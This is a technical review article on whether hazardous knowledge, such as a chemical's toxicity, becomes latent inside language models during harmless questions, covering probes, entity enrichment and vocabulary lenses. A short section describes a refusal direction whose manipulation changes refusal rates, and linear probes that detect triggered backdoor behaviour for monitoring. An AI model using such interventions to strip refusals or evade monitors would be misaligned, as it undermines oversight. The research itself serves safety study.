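# Hazardous knowledge that becomes active inside a language model during benign questions

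## What it means for knowledge to be active inside a model

Large language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from vast amounts of text, some of which describes poisons, disease-causing microbes and ways of breaking into computers. Developers train them to decline requests for help causing harm. This training works on a model's answers, but a harmless question that names a dangerous thing may still activate knowledge inside the model that the user did not ask for, including knowledge about the danger.

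If a user asks for the atomic number of chlorine, the complete answer is 17. Chlorine is also a halogen, one of a family of reactive elements, and a toxic gas, but neither fact belongs in the answer. Whether "halogen" or "toxic" is still active while the model produces "17" depends on what "active" means. The methods for looking inside a model measure at least four different things under that name.

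### From prompt to answer

A model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design that nearly all current language models share, there is one such vector at every token position. This vector is the residual stream, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, give the update at layer ℓ as

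h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ, and h′(ℓ) is the stream once the attention step has made its addition. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately, and often retrieves facts. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the next token of the answer comes from those scores.

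Because layers add to the residual stream, it gives each layer what *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as a direct pathway to any later one. As a result, information can stay in the stream after the step that needed it, or when no later step needs it.

The number 17 isn't in the user's question, so it must come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed between conversations. Knowledge in the weights is there whatever the user types, while the contents of the residual stream exist only as the model processes a particular text and depend on both the weights and the prompt.

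A model can store a fact in its weights and still fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The study counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage as a lead-in, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them with subject and object reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, yet failed to recall 25 to 33% when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning. Knowing what a model has learned is therefore not enough to determine what it will recall in response to a given question.

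Refusal training also changes the weights. Developers show a model harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing, until it declines such requests on its own. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes this training as shaping the policy through which hazardous knowledge is expressed, so the knowledge may remain. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, keeps separate scores for what a model knows, how well it resists attempts to extract that knowledge, and how harmful its answers are when it gives them. The scores are separate because one model may know hazardous facts and still refuse, while another may refuse nearly everything but give dangerous help on the few requests it accepts.

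### The linear probe

Most evidence about what a residual stream contains comes from probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from a model's internal state. To build one for "halogen", a researcher would run prompts about many elements through the model, save the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and token position, mark each vector yes or no, and fit the weights w and the offset b in

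P(halogen) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_dh_d + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h₁ to h_d are the d numbers in the vector (4,096 in the open model Llama-2-7B). The probe takes their weighted sum, and the sigmoid function σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses this form, without the offset, to test whether a given piece of information is present in an activation. The probe reads the activation without changing the model.

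If the probe does well on prompts it was not trained on, a weighted sum of the vector's entries is enough to predict the label. A flexible enough classifier can compute a property that the model never represented, or fit noise, so researchers prefer simple probes and compare them with control probes of the same kind trained on randomly assigned labels. Barez and colleagues also warn against concluding that a property is absent because a probe failed to find it.

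Chlorine has atomic number 17 and also belongs to group 17 of the periodic table, so a probe that reads "17" from chlorine alone could be detecting either fact. Only a probe fitted across many elements can tell them apart. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, fitted such probes and recovered an element's group from prompts that asked only for its atomic number. It is therefore reasonable to guess that "halogen" is active when a model is asked for chlorine's atomic number. Guessing the same about "toxic" is an extrapolation, since group membership is a harmless attribute.

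### Four senses of "active"

| Sense | Meaning | Usual test | What it would take for "toxic" in the chlorine question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A classifier can recover the information from the internal state | Train a probe | A probe tells toxic elements from harmless ones while the model works on atomic numbers |
| Verbalizable | The information has a form that the model could put into words if the occasion arose | Translate the state into vocabulary words | "Toxic" ranks high among the words that the state disposes the model to produce |
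| Causally used | The information affects what the model computes next | Remove or swap it and compare the outputs | Removing it changes the answer, or the probability of the answer |
| Expressed | The information appears in the answer | Read the answer | The model adds that chlorine is poisonous |

A bare "17" expresses nothing about toxicity. If the model's internal states still contain that information, it is latent, and the other three rows describe ways it could be latent. Experiments on harmless material show that information can fit the description in one row without fitting the next.

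A concept can be decodable from a model's activations without showing up in words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examined models that each carried a hidden concept. In some conditions, probes identified the concept almost perfectly, but the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate layer, did not rank the corresponding word highly. The logit lens itself may cause part of this gap, because it assumes that middle layers use the same format as the last one. Even so, a successful probe for "toxic" would not establish that the model was close to mentioning toxicity.

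Probes can also succeed by reading directions that the model does not use. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained probes to read people's birth years from Llama-2-7B. They then took the value along the probe's direction from a prompt about one person, say someone born in the 1980s, and transplanted it into a prompt about another, born in the 1920s. If the model relied on that direction, its prediction of the birth decade should have changed. The ordinary probe read birth years most accurately on the 8,000 prompts used to fit it, but transplanting along its direction left an error of 13.7, the same as with no transplant. A regularized probe, which penalizes large weights, read birth years less accurately but cut the error to 7.1. A direction optimized for the transplant itself cut it to 6.4.

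The algebra explains why. Along each principal direction of the activations, the fitted weight is

w = covariance with the label / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the size of the penalty and n the number of examples. With λ at zero, a direction that hardly varies has a tiny denominator, so a chance correlation with the label earns it an enormous weight. The model does have a usable representation of birth year in this case. The ordinary probe read the year well and pointed somewhere else.

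*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a similar split between what can be decoded and what the model uses, in tiny two-layer models that learned to close nested brackets. How deeply a bracket is nested, how far apart two brackets are and which bracket is currently open were all decodable. Erasing the nesting-depth direction from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the model's attention to the currently open bracket cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 for blocking a random connection. There were signs that depth and distance help steer attention, so the model may still make some use of them. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports that Gemma, a full-sized model, has a decodable signal for whether an earlier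 gain or loss had been realized, but pushing the model along that signal did not reliably change the risks it took.

A model may also hold information that it could put into words but isn't using for the task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but never named. They read its internal states with the Jacobian lens, a method that translates a state into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readouts at similar rates whatever the task was. The researchers then replaced the internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model now answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked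 to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

The reverse case also appeared in the same experiments. The model can break lines of text at roughly the right width, which requires keeping track of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens while it did so, and altering the lens's count did not move the line breaks. Numbers appeared once a question required the count. Whether information is verbalizable, and whether the model uses it in that form, depends on the task as well as the text. "Toxic" could therefore be readable throughout the chlorine question without contributing to the answer "17".

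A model can also use knowledge without expressing it. Gurnee and colleagues prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" was not in the prompt or the answer, but it appeared in the middle layers, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Conversely, a model can give the wrong answer even when the right one can be decoded from its internal state. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) measures this gap as a probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of the model's own yes-or-no output on the same questions about cause and effect. It counts an answer as encoded only if the probe's output flips when the question reverses cause and effect, and if control directions perform at chance.

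Interventions also have limits. Erasing a piece of information may leave behaviour unchanged because the model holds a second copy elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues point out. Even when an intervention changes the output, it doesn't establish what role the information played. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stresses this difference between causal relevance and causal role. The difference matters for hazards because, if removing the concept "toxic" changes an answer about a chemical, the concept may have contributed to a safety warning, a refusal or a harmful instruction.

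### Knowing that something is dangerous and knowing how to do harm

The hazard label "toxic" records that chlorine is dangerous, a fact that is in any encyclopedia and that a model needs to warn people. Operational knowledge is knowledge of how to cause harm with something, and refusal training is meant to keep it out of answers. A model can represent the label without representing any procedure for causing harm.

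Yang and colleagues use a version of this distinction in their measurements. They translate the model's internal states into words and sort the words by function. Some words only identify a hazard, while others name a harmful goal or outcome. A word counts as operational if it supplies a method, a resource or a way of avoiding detection. Other categories cover protective measures, benign analysis and words with no clear role. A word's category depends on the prompt. For example, a term for a computer intrusion may identify the attack under discussion, supply a means of access or belong to a description of a defence.

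But even their operational category consists of single words. Published examples include "credentials" and "phishing", which were read from a model as it refused harmful requests. A one-word readout doesn't contain a procedure's steps, their order or the specifics. In its basic form, the Jacobian lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, so it is far better at finding labels than instructions. Finding that "toxic" is active during the chlorine question, in any of the four senses, would be evidence only about that label.

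### Refusal, leakage and monitoring

Three questions about safety follow, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

One question is whether latent activation weakens refusal. It would do so only if the hazardous information affected whatever produces refusals, and a probe result cannot establish that. Researchers can test for this effect because they know how to change refusal by intervening inside the model. Barez and colleagues describe a direction in the residual stream, the average difference between a model's states on prompts it refuses and on matched prompts it answers. Interventions along this direction strongly change how often the model refuses.

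Another question is whether hazardous knowledge leaks through benign answers. To leak, the knowledge has to affect the output, if only by slightly changing the wording or the probabilities of words. When a model is asked for chlorine's atomic number, the answer "17" reads the same whether or not "toxic" was active while the model produced it. A leak would also have to contain more than the label "toxic" to help someone who already knows that chlorine is poisonous.

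The last question is whether latent activation helps a monitor that reads a model's internal states to flag dangerous conversations. Decodability may be enough here. Barez and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. A simple linear probe separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance. This result did not require showing that the model used the direction the probe read. But a monitor that responds to "toxic" wherever it is decodable may also flag a student's question about atomic numbers.

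## How naming an entity calls up facts the question did not ask for

When a language model processes a name, it adds many pieces of information about the named thing to the residual stream, and attention later picks out the piece needed to answer the question. Researchers worked out this account using harmless facts about people, places and companies. If it also holds for chemicals and their dangers, a question about chlorine's atomic number could call up information about its toxicity.

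### Enrichment at the entity's name

In this account, early layers first gather the tokens of a name into one representation at its last token, where the MLPs add attributes of the entity. Researchers call this enrichment. Information from the words that state what the user wants to know, such as "atomic number", then moves to the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Finally, attention heads at that position copy the matching attribute from the name's last token. Attention heads are the units that make up the attention step in a layer, and each has its own weights that determine which tokens it reads and what it copies from them.

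A model might retrieve more than a question needs partly because of word order. In models of this kind, each position can use only the text up to that point. In "Chlorine's atomic number is", the words "atomic number" come after "Chlorine", so what the model retrieves at "Chlorine" cannot depend on which attribute the user wants. In "The atomic number of chlorine is", the model could retrieve more selectively, but its design doesn't require it to.

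In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) established the three steps in two early open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They tested each model on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. To find out when information reaches the last position, they blocked that position's attention to chosen words, several layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking attention to the entity's name in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35 to 45%. This effect peaked in earlier layers, which is why the relation comes before the entity in the three steps.

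They then examined what the entity's last token contained. They applied the logit lens to its vector and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens, T. Separately, they collected a set A of words from Wikipedia passages about the entity, leaving out common words. Their measure of enrichment was

attributes rate = (number of tokens in both T and A) / (number of tokens in T)

The rate climbed through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of the vectors that enter the first layer for the same name had a rate of 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. For the American football player Joe Montana, the top tokens in GPT-J included "NFL", "quarterback", "retired" and "Award". These words relate to different questions, and a prompt about Montana would normally need only one of them.

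Most of this material comes from the MLPs. When Geva and colleagues cancelled the updates from early MLPs at the name's last token, the attributes rate in GPT-2 fell by about 88%. Cancelling attention updates reduced it by less than 30%. Attention mattered more for extracting the answer. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention update to the last position had the correct answer as its top-ranked token, although that answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the entity's representation.

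The attributes rate measures association, which is looser than factual knowledge. GPT-2's list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, includes "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Geva and colleagues also acknowledge that the logit lens is only an approximation. Still, association may be enough to bring up a hazard label. Texts about chlorine often mention that it is toxic, so "toxic" is plausibly among the words that the name activates.

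### Attention heads that extract unasked facts

Extraction is also less selective than the three steps suggest. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) examined individual attention heads on prompts such as an athlete's name followed by "plays the sport of". It identified subject heads, which attend mainly to the entity and extract its attributes. These heads activate for any factual prompt, even one about a kind of attribute they do not handle. The study describes such cases as misfires because the heads extract attributes irrelevant to the question.

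Relation heads work from the other side. They attend to the words that state the relation and extract many answers of the right kind, such as a range of sports, while mixed heads draw on both parts of the prompt. The model adds all these contributions together, so the score of a candidate answer is roughly

score = support from the entity + support from the relation

The right answer gets support from both the entity and the relation. If the chlorine question works the same way, "chlorine" and "atomic number" both raise the score of "17", while only "chlorine" raises "halogen" and only "atomic number" raises "11", the atomic number of sodium. The model can then carry "halogen" to the answer position and still answer correctly without filtering it out, because "17" has the highest total.

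Facts the question did not ask for may be found at more than one token. Enrichment puts them at the entity's token, but subject heads can also copy them to the last token, where many probes read the residual stream.

### Redundant paths and entity cells

The early account left open how many layers it takes to retrieve a single fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, investigated this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 prompts for each. One prompt asks for Angela Merkel's mother tongue. They fed the representation of Merkel through only a few chosen layers and gave the skipped layers the representation of Bill Gates instead. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name. By repeating this, they found a minimal path for each fact, meaning a set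 of layers from which none can be removed without losing the answer. They then searched for alternative paths, which were allowed to end at a later layer.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average length of the main path, counting the input embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Average layer at which the main path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
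| Facts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average layer at which the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

On average, the entity's token contains everything needed for the answer within the first quarter of the model's layers. Usually no single layer supplies the fact, and most facts have a second route through deeper layers. In about a third of cases, the researchers could build a working path by joining the start of one route to the end of the other. They note that a model may not use the alternative routes when nobody interferes with it. Even so, backup routes like these can hide the effect of erasing a fact.

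Different relations also tended to use different sets of layers, which complicates the idea that enrichment loads everything about an entity in a single event. Hochman and colleagues traced only the fact each prompt asked for, so their results do not show how many other facts the model retrieves at the same time.

The step of recognizing the entity seems to be more concentrated. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched seven models for neurons that respond to a particular entity. A neuron here is one unit inside an MLP, which detects a pattern in the residual stream and writes a corresponding vector back. For each of 200 well-known people and places, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and ranked every neuron by

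stability = (average activation)² / (standard deviation of the activation)

with activations measured relative to unrelated prompts. A high score means that the neuron responds strongly to the entity whatever the prompt says about it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of the entities.

Yona and colleagues then intervened on these neurons, which they call entity cells. Reversing and amplifying the activation of the cell for Barack Obama reduced a score of the model's recall about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 showed a selective effect like this. In another test, they replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X an average entity representation and activated one cell. For 63.3% of the 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name, a correct answer was among its five most likely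 next tokens. When they activated the wrong entity's cell, this fell to 1.8%.

Activating a single neuron can therefore let a model retrieve facts about a specific entity, at least in this model. The same neuron responded to most misspellings of the entity's name and to its forms in other languages. These effects were weaker in other model families, all the entities were popular, and the researchers tuned the activation strength separately for each entity. The results are compatible with the distributed paths that Hochman and colleagues found, because a model could identify an entity with a few neurons and then need several layers to retrieve each fact about it.

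A prompt may not have to name the entity. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) tested three small models on descriptions of 200 everyday objects without the objects' names. A similarity measure and a test that transplanted internal states both suggested that the state after a description contained information about the missing name. The evidence was weak when the transplant covered only one token position, and a third method stayed near chance. A description of a chemical might activate its name in the same way, but the experiment covered only everyday objects.

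### Recovering an element's group from its atomic number

The closest published evidence on the chlorine question comes from a February 2025 preprint by Ge Lei and Samuel Cooper of Imperial College London. They tested Llama models on only the first 50 elements, from hydrogen to tin, because one of the smaller models sometimes gave wrong facts about heavier ones. They wrote 11 templates in which the next token should be the fact itself, such as "The atomic number of Al is" and "Al's atomic number is". This gave 550 prompts for each attribute.

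For every layer, they saved the residual-stream vector at the last token and fitted linear probes to predict the element's group as a number. One probe used vectors from prompts that asked for the group. The other used vectors from prompts that asked for the atomic number and never mentioned groups. They scored each with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average group)

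An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the probe does no better than giving the average group every time.

In the early and middle layers, the two probes could predict chlorine's group from the model's internal state about as well when the prompt asked for its atomic number as when it asked for the group. In the later layers, the probe for the atomic-number prompts scored well below the other. Lei and Cooper plot these R² scores as curves without printing the values, so the result rests on comparing the curves, and any figure for either probe would be an estimate from the chart. The R² values in the preprint's appendix are from a different experiment.

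In the journal version, *Do Llamas understand the periodic table?*, published in October, Lei and Cooper (2025) broadened the test to several pairs of attributes, chosen so that one attribute was not a simple linear function of the other. They also added a condition in which the prompt had not yet mentioned any attribute.

| Condition | Where the vector comes from | Example with group as the target |
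|---|---|---|
| Matching | Last token of a prompt about the target attribute | After "The group of Al is" |
| Non-matching | Last token of a prompt about another attribute | After "The atomic number of Al is" |
| No mention | The element's own token, before any attribute appears | At "Al" |

Probes recovered the target attribute in all three conditions. In early layers, they did best in the no-mention condition, probably because its vector comes from the element's own token. The name alone was enough to make the attribute recoverable, which fits the enrichment account.

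Halfway through the model, an attribute was easier to read from prompts that asked about a different attribute than from prompts that mentioned none. Lei and Cooper suggest that related attributes are entangled at this depth, so that asking for one makes another easier to read. In support, they found that a linear map could predict one attribute's representation from another's, and that the fit was best in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 70B. On this interpretation, asking for an element's atomic number would help bring out its group as well.

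After about 60% of the model's depth, the attribute was most accessible in matching prompts, less so in no-mention prompts, and least in non-matching prompts. The gap between matching and non-matching prompts widened towards the last layer. This trend was significant in 14 of 15 combinations of model and attribute, with a median trend statistic of 0.77, where 1 means the gap grows at every step. The unasked attribute becomes less accessible as the model computes its answer, so a probe's result depends heavily on the layer it reads.

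Even the requested attribute is imprecise in the model's middle layers. Lei and Cooper trained probes to name an element's exact group from prompts that asked for it, and accuracy was close to 1.0 in the last layer but only about 0.6 in the middle layers. Most of the errors they examined in Llama 3.1 70B were near misses. A near miss could place chlorine in the neighbouring group, the noble gases, which hardly react with anything. A probe with a good R² can therefore still be wrong about what kind of substance an element is.

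### Could the probe have learned the groups by itself?

These results have another possible explanation. Every prompt names its element, so a probe that can recognize chlorine from the model's vector could have learned during its own training that chlorine belongs to group 17. The vector would then need to contain only the element's identity.

The size of the vectors makes this a serious possibility. Let v₁ to v₅₀ be the average vectors for the 50 elements. Fifty vectors with thousands of entries each will almost always be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. In that case, for any 50 target numbers y₁ to y₅₀, there are weights w such that

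w · vᵢ = yᵢ for every element i

With only 50 elements, a linear probe can perfectly fit either their real groups or random numbers, so its simplicity does little to prevent a spurious fit.

Good performance on new prompts would not rule out that the probe has memorized a number for each element. In a visualization of the middle layers, Lei and Cooper found that the 11 prompts about an element formed a tight cluster. If a probe has seen some of chlorine's prompts, another prompt about chlorine will produce a similar vector, and the probe will output the number it has already learned for chlorine.

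Models carry strong information about which entity they are processing. The entity cells are one sign of this, and Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) report another in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*. They took the vector at the last token of a name and trained a short prompt that made the model write out the whole name from that vector alone. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. One of the best models reproduced only 9% of random three-token sequences, so the ability is largely specific to entities.

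How Lei and Cooper divided their data therefore matters. They used 5-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests the probe on each part after training it on the other four. If each part contained all the prompts about 10 elements, no test element would appear in the training data. But if prompts about all 50 elements were mixed at random, the training data would include about eight of the 10 other prompts about the same element as each test prompt. The two papers' descriptions of the method do not specify which division they used, but their code is public and could settle it.

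Two of their results suggest that the probes depended on more than each element's identity. If the probes had memorized the elements, they should have predicted the exact group with much better than 60% accuracy in the middle layers, where each element's prompts cluster together. The late drop in accuracy is also hard to explain by memorization. Near the end of an atomic-number prompt, the model is preparing to produce a number that belongs to only one element, so the element should still be easy to recognize, yet the group becomes harder to recover. This evidence is indirect, because a heavily regularized probe could also fail to memorize the elements.

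A control task tests directly whether a probe is memorizing. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks for probes of grammar, because a probe might learn that "walk" is a verb without using any grammatical information from the model. To build a control task, a researcher gives each word in the vocabulary one random label and relabels the whole dataset to match (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025). These labels are unrelated to grammar, so if a probe predicts them, the probe itself must have learned which label goes with each word.

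To compare probes trained on the real and the random labels, Barez and colleagues give the measure

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The control would assign each element a random group, such as 3 for chlorine and 11 for carbon, and keep it the same in all 11 prompts. If the probe predicted these false groups as well as the true ones, its success with the true ones would show only that it can identify the element.

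*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this design because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always gets the same label in a control task. The control may therefore be unnaturally easy and reward pure memorization. This objection is weaker for the periodic table, because chlorine is in group 17 in every sentence.

Researchers now adapt control tasks to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a state copied from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer elsewhere. States from earlier in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control gave every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states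 at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. A similar control for the elements would test whether a probe relies on the element's name.

An even simpler test uses elements that the probe was not trained on. If chlorine was left out of the probe's training data, the probe cannot have memorized chlorine's group, so it would have to rely on something that chlorine shares with other halogens.

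Lei and Cooper did hold out whole elements in a separate experiment. Leaving out one element at a time, they fitted a linear map between the other 49 elements' vectors and a set of coordinates. The coordinates that worked well placed the elements on a three-dimensional spiral, for example

(cos θ, sin θ, r), with θ = 2π × group / 18

where r is the atomic number. They used the map in reverse to construct a vector for the missing element, inserted it at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 70B, and had the model complete a prompt about the element's atomic number. In the preprint's results, 70% of the answers were within 2 of the correct number. Using r alone gave 38%, and scrambling the angles gave 20%.

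Information about the group thus improved a vector that the model used to answer a question about atomic number. This comes closer to showing causal use than any of the probe results. But an element's group follows from its atomic number, so the two are tightly linked. Plain numbers with no mention of elements also reached 48% in a similar spiral, against 72% for elements, so part of the effect may come from how the model represents numbers. Toxicity has no comparable link to atomic number and would be much less useful for answering the question.

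### From harmless attributes to hazardous ones

These experiments probed for harmless attributes, such as atomic number and group, and not for toxicity or any other hazard. Extending the findings to the label "toxic" requires several assumptions, some safer than others.

One assumption is that models store hazard labels the way they store other attributes. This is plausible because enrichment seems to follow associations in text, and many texts mention the dangers of well-known poisons. But toxicity depends on the dose and the chemical form, and unlike an element's group, it doesn't fit a regular numerical structure like the periodic table. The overlap between attributes that Lei and Cooper found in the middle layers could be largely due to that structure.

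Another assumption is that a probe for "toxic" would detect toxicity. The 50 elements include arsenic and cadmium, so a researcher could relabel the existing vectors as toxic or harmless. However, toxicity varies with an element's position in the table, so a probe might predict the label from the element's group or from whether it is a heavy metal. A fair test would hold out whole elements and compare elements within the same group. For instance, zinc and cadmium are both in group 12, but zinc is an essential nutrient and cadmium is a poison.

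These results also may not carry over to chatbots, because Lei and Cooper tested for unasked attributes with unfinished sentences, whereas users ask questions. For attributes that the prompt did request, they found that questions made the attributes harder to recover in the later layers than unfinished sentences did, and the gap grew significantly with depth in 12 of 15 combinations of model and attribute. This may be because a reply to a question often begins with a word such as "The", so the last token of the prompt has less to do with the fact. An unasked hazard label could be even harder to recover from that token, although it might remain readable at the name itself.

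Chatbots have also gone through refusal training, which GPT-2 and GPT-J had not. Yona and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-7B to follow instructions did not change its entity cells. This suggests that such training does not affect how a model recognizes entities, but it is little evidence of whether the training changes the hazardous facts that recognition brings up. Results for chlorine may also not apply to an obscure microbe, because Morand and colleagues found that how often a name appeared in training text largely determined whether a model could reconstruct it.

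Even if these assumptions hold, the findings do not extend to operational knowledge. Every experiment here dealt with an attribute that fits in a word or a number, and none tested whether a name alone calls up a whole procedure.

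## Translating a model's internal states into words

A probe detects only the concepts its designers chose, and it needs labelled examples. Other methods translate the residual stream into words without labels, so they can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for.

### The logit lens

After its last layer, a model rescales the residual stream to a standard size, a step called normalization, and multiplies it by an output matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same two steps early, to the stream after some layer ℓ:

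logit lens(h(ℓ)) = W · norm(h(ℓ))

This gives each token the score it would get if the remaining layers added nothing. *J-Space* (2026), an introduction to this research, shows the result for Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, on a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The lower layers gave filler such as "been" and "not".

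The logit lens does poorly in earlier layers because later layers change how the stream encodes information as well as adding to it. The tuned lens tries to correct for this by learning, for each layer, the linear map that best predicts the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that this training goal favors the final answer over intermediate steps. On a prompt with "Mars" as the intermediate step and "red" as the answer, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. On the chlorine question, such a lens would tend to give "17" and hide whatever else the stream contained.

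### Deriving the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, starts from what an internal state does to the model's later computation. Suppose a researcher makes a small change δ to the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at position t and at every later position t′. For a small enough δ,

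change in h(final, t′) ≈ [∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)] · δ

The term in brackets is a Jacobian, a matrix that shows how much each number in the final stream changes when each number in the earlier stream changes.

The Jacobian for a single prompt mixes two things: which words a state generally makes the model more likely to say, and what the model is doing with that state in this prompt. When the prompt asks how many legs a web-spinning animal has, strengthening "spider" makes "8" more likely. Across many unrelated texts, the more consistent effect should be on the word "spider" itself. Gurnee and colleagues therefore took the average

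J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

They used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text like that used to train language models. Applying the output vocabulary then gives the lens:

J-lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ)))

The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula ranks tokens exactly as the logit lens does. Because the average includes later positions, a word can rank high even when the model is unlikely to output it next.

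Each token also gets its own direction in the residual stream. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) writes this direction as

v = J(ℓ)ᵀ · u

where u is the token's row of the output matrix, adjusted for the linear part of the normalization. A small push along v raises the token's score faster, on average across contexts, than a push of the same size in any other direction. Apart from normalization, the token's score for a state h is the product v · h. The lens thus resembles a set of linear probes, one per token, whose weights come from the model's own computation.

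The lens avoids one problem with probes because it is not trained on chlorine labelled "toxic", so it cannot have memorized that label. But the directions for different tokens overlap, so "toxic" could still get some of its score from its similarity to another active word.

On the Gemma prompt, "spiders" appeared in the Jacobian lens at layer 21 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens showed anything similar. Gurnee and colleagues tested six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps and found that the Jacobian lens recovered those steps more reliably than either alternative, even when they averaged over only 10 sequences.

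### How much of a concept the lens captures

A word's direction captures only a small part of how a model represents the corresponding concept. To measure this, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to talk about a concept, recorded its state just before the reply, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They then approximated the difference with a positive combination of 16 lens directions. This combination, the verbalizable part of the vector, accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

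They next compared what the two parts do. In one test, the model had to pick an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. The researchers replaced the representation of its choice with that of another item, for example soccer with rugby, and counted the swap as a success if the new item entered the model's five most likely outputs. In another test, the model had to infer an unstated intermediate concept, like the spider in the question about legs. A swap in this test succeeded only if the answer implied by the new concept became the most likely output.

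| What the researchers swapped | Success when the model named its choice | Success when the model reasoned through an unstated step |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The verbalizable part of the concept's representation | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the relevant lens directions held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that even the remainder has most of its effect by feeding into the verbalizable part in later layers.

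The first test partly confirms what the lens was built to do, since its directions are defined by their effect on what the model says. The second is more informative because the model never says the swapped word. Swaps of the intermediate also took effect earlier in the model than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17%, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate before it has computed the answer. This is evidence against the objection that the direction for "spider" contains some of "8", so that swapping spiders for ants changes the answer directly.

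The researchers also rescaled all the changes in the first test to the same size, so the 59% and 5% compare the effects of equally large changes. In an ordinary state, however, the verbalizable part is much smaller than the remainder.

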